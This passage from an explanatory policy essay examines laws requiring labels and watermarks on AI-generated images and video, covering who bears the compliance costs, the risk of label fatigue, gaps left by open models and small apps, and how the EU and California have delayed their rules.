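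The Google case also doesn't show whether the watermark helps viewers in India, South Korea or Vietnam. The evidence of compliance comes from Google's own announcement and help page, so it isn't independent. Someone could test compliance by downloading files from accounts in each of the three countries and in several countries without such laws, then repeating the test every few months.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, tells customers that disclosure rules are changing and that major software companies are moving towards visible labels as well as metadata. If Adobe is right, laws may be encouraging some companies to add visible labels while Google makes its own optional.

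### Who bears the cost, and who escapes?

Labelling laws can burden people who don't want to deceive anyone. In *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a user of Google's video model complained that the visible watermark ruined its output for everything "from an instagram post to a feature film". Most users can now turn the watermark off, but a filmmaker in Hanoi may have to deliver work with it while a competitor in Paris can remove it. Two ways to reduce this burden are to treat art and satire separately, as the EU does, and to provide unmarked copies on request, as China does.

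Google and Meta object that labels could also burden viewers. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that too many overlapping labels would make it harder for people to get clear information. Meta wrote of "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land. Too many labels could make people ignore them, but the evidence so far suggests there are too few, since platforms left most of the AI posts in Indicator's first audit unlabelled.

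A more serious problem is that companies can obey Article 50 while most viewers never learn that a picture is AI-generated. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat. Professional publishers have to add a visible label to a deepfake, but the person who sent the picture to the chat usually doesn't have to. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) argues more broadly that the rules can improve transparency but can't by themselves deal with foreign interference and political division.

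The laws may also miss the tools that cause the most trouble. Someone running an open model at home can leave out the mark, and the EU code asks the makers of open-source systems only to warn users in the documentation against removing metadata. Small apps may ignore the law because they expect no regulator to notice them. Rijsbosch and colleagues audited image generators in 2025, before the EU duty applied. Repeating the audit now that the grace period is over would show whether smaller apps have started marking their images or the law mainly affects companies that already did.

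Lawmakers could also lock in a technique that attackers soon defeat. The AI Act reduces this risk by setting goals for marks without naming a technology. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues lets companies replace the two marks with something else, even a single technique, if they prove it works at least as well. The EU's AI Office will review the code at least every two years. That is slow for image generators, since OpenAI released three new versions of ChatGPT Images in 2026.

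Lawmakers can also weaken legal duties by delaying them. The EU's July law gave makers of existing generators the extra four months to begin marking. It also changed the timetable for high-risk AI systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. California lawmakers postponed their transparency law by seven months. But legislators had to vote on these delays and publish the new dates, whereas OpenAI's Pro subscribers learned that Sora 2's watermark was gone by looking at their own videos.
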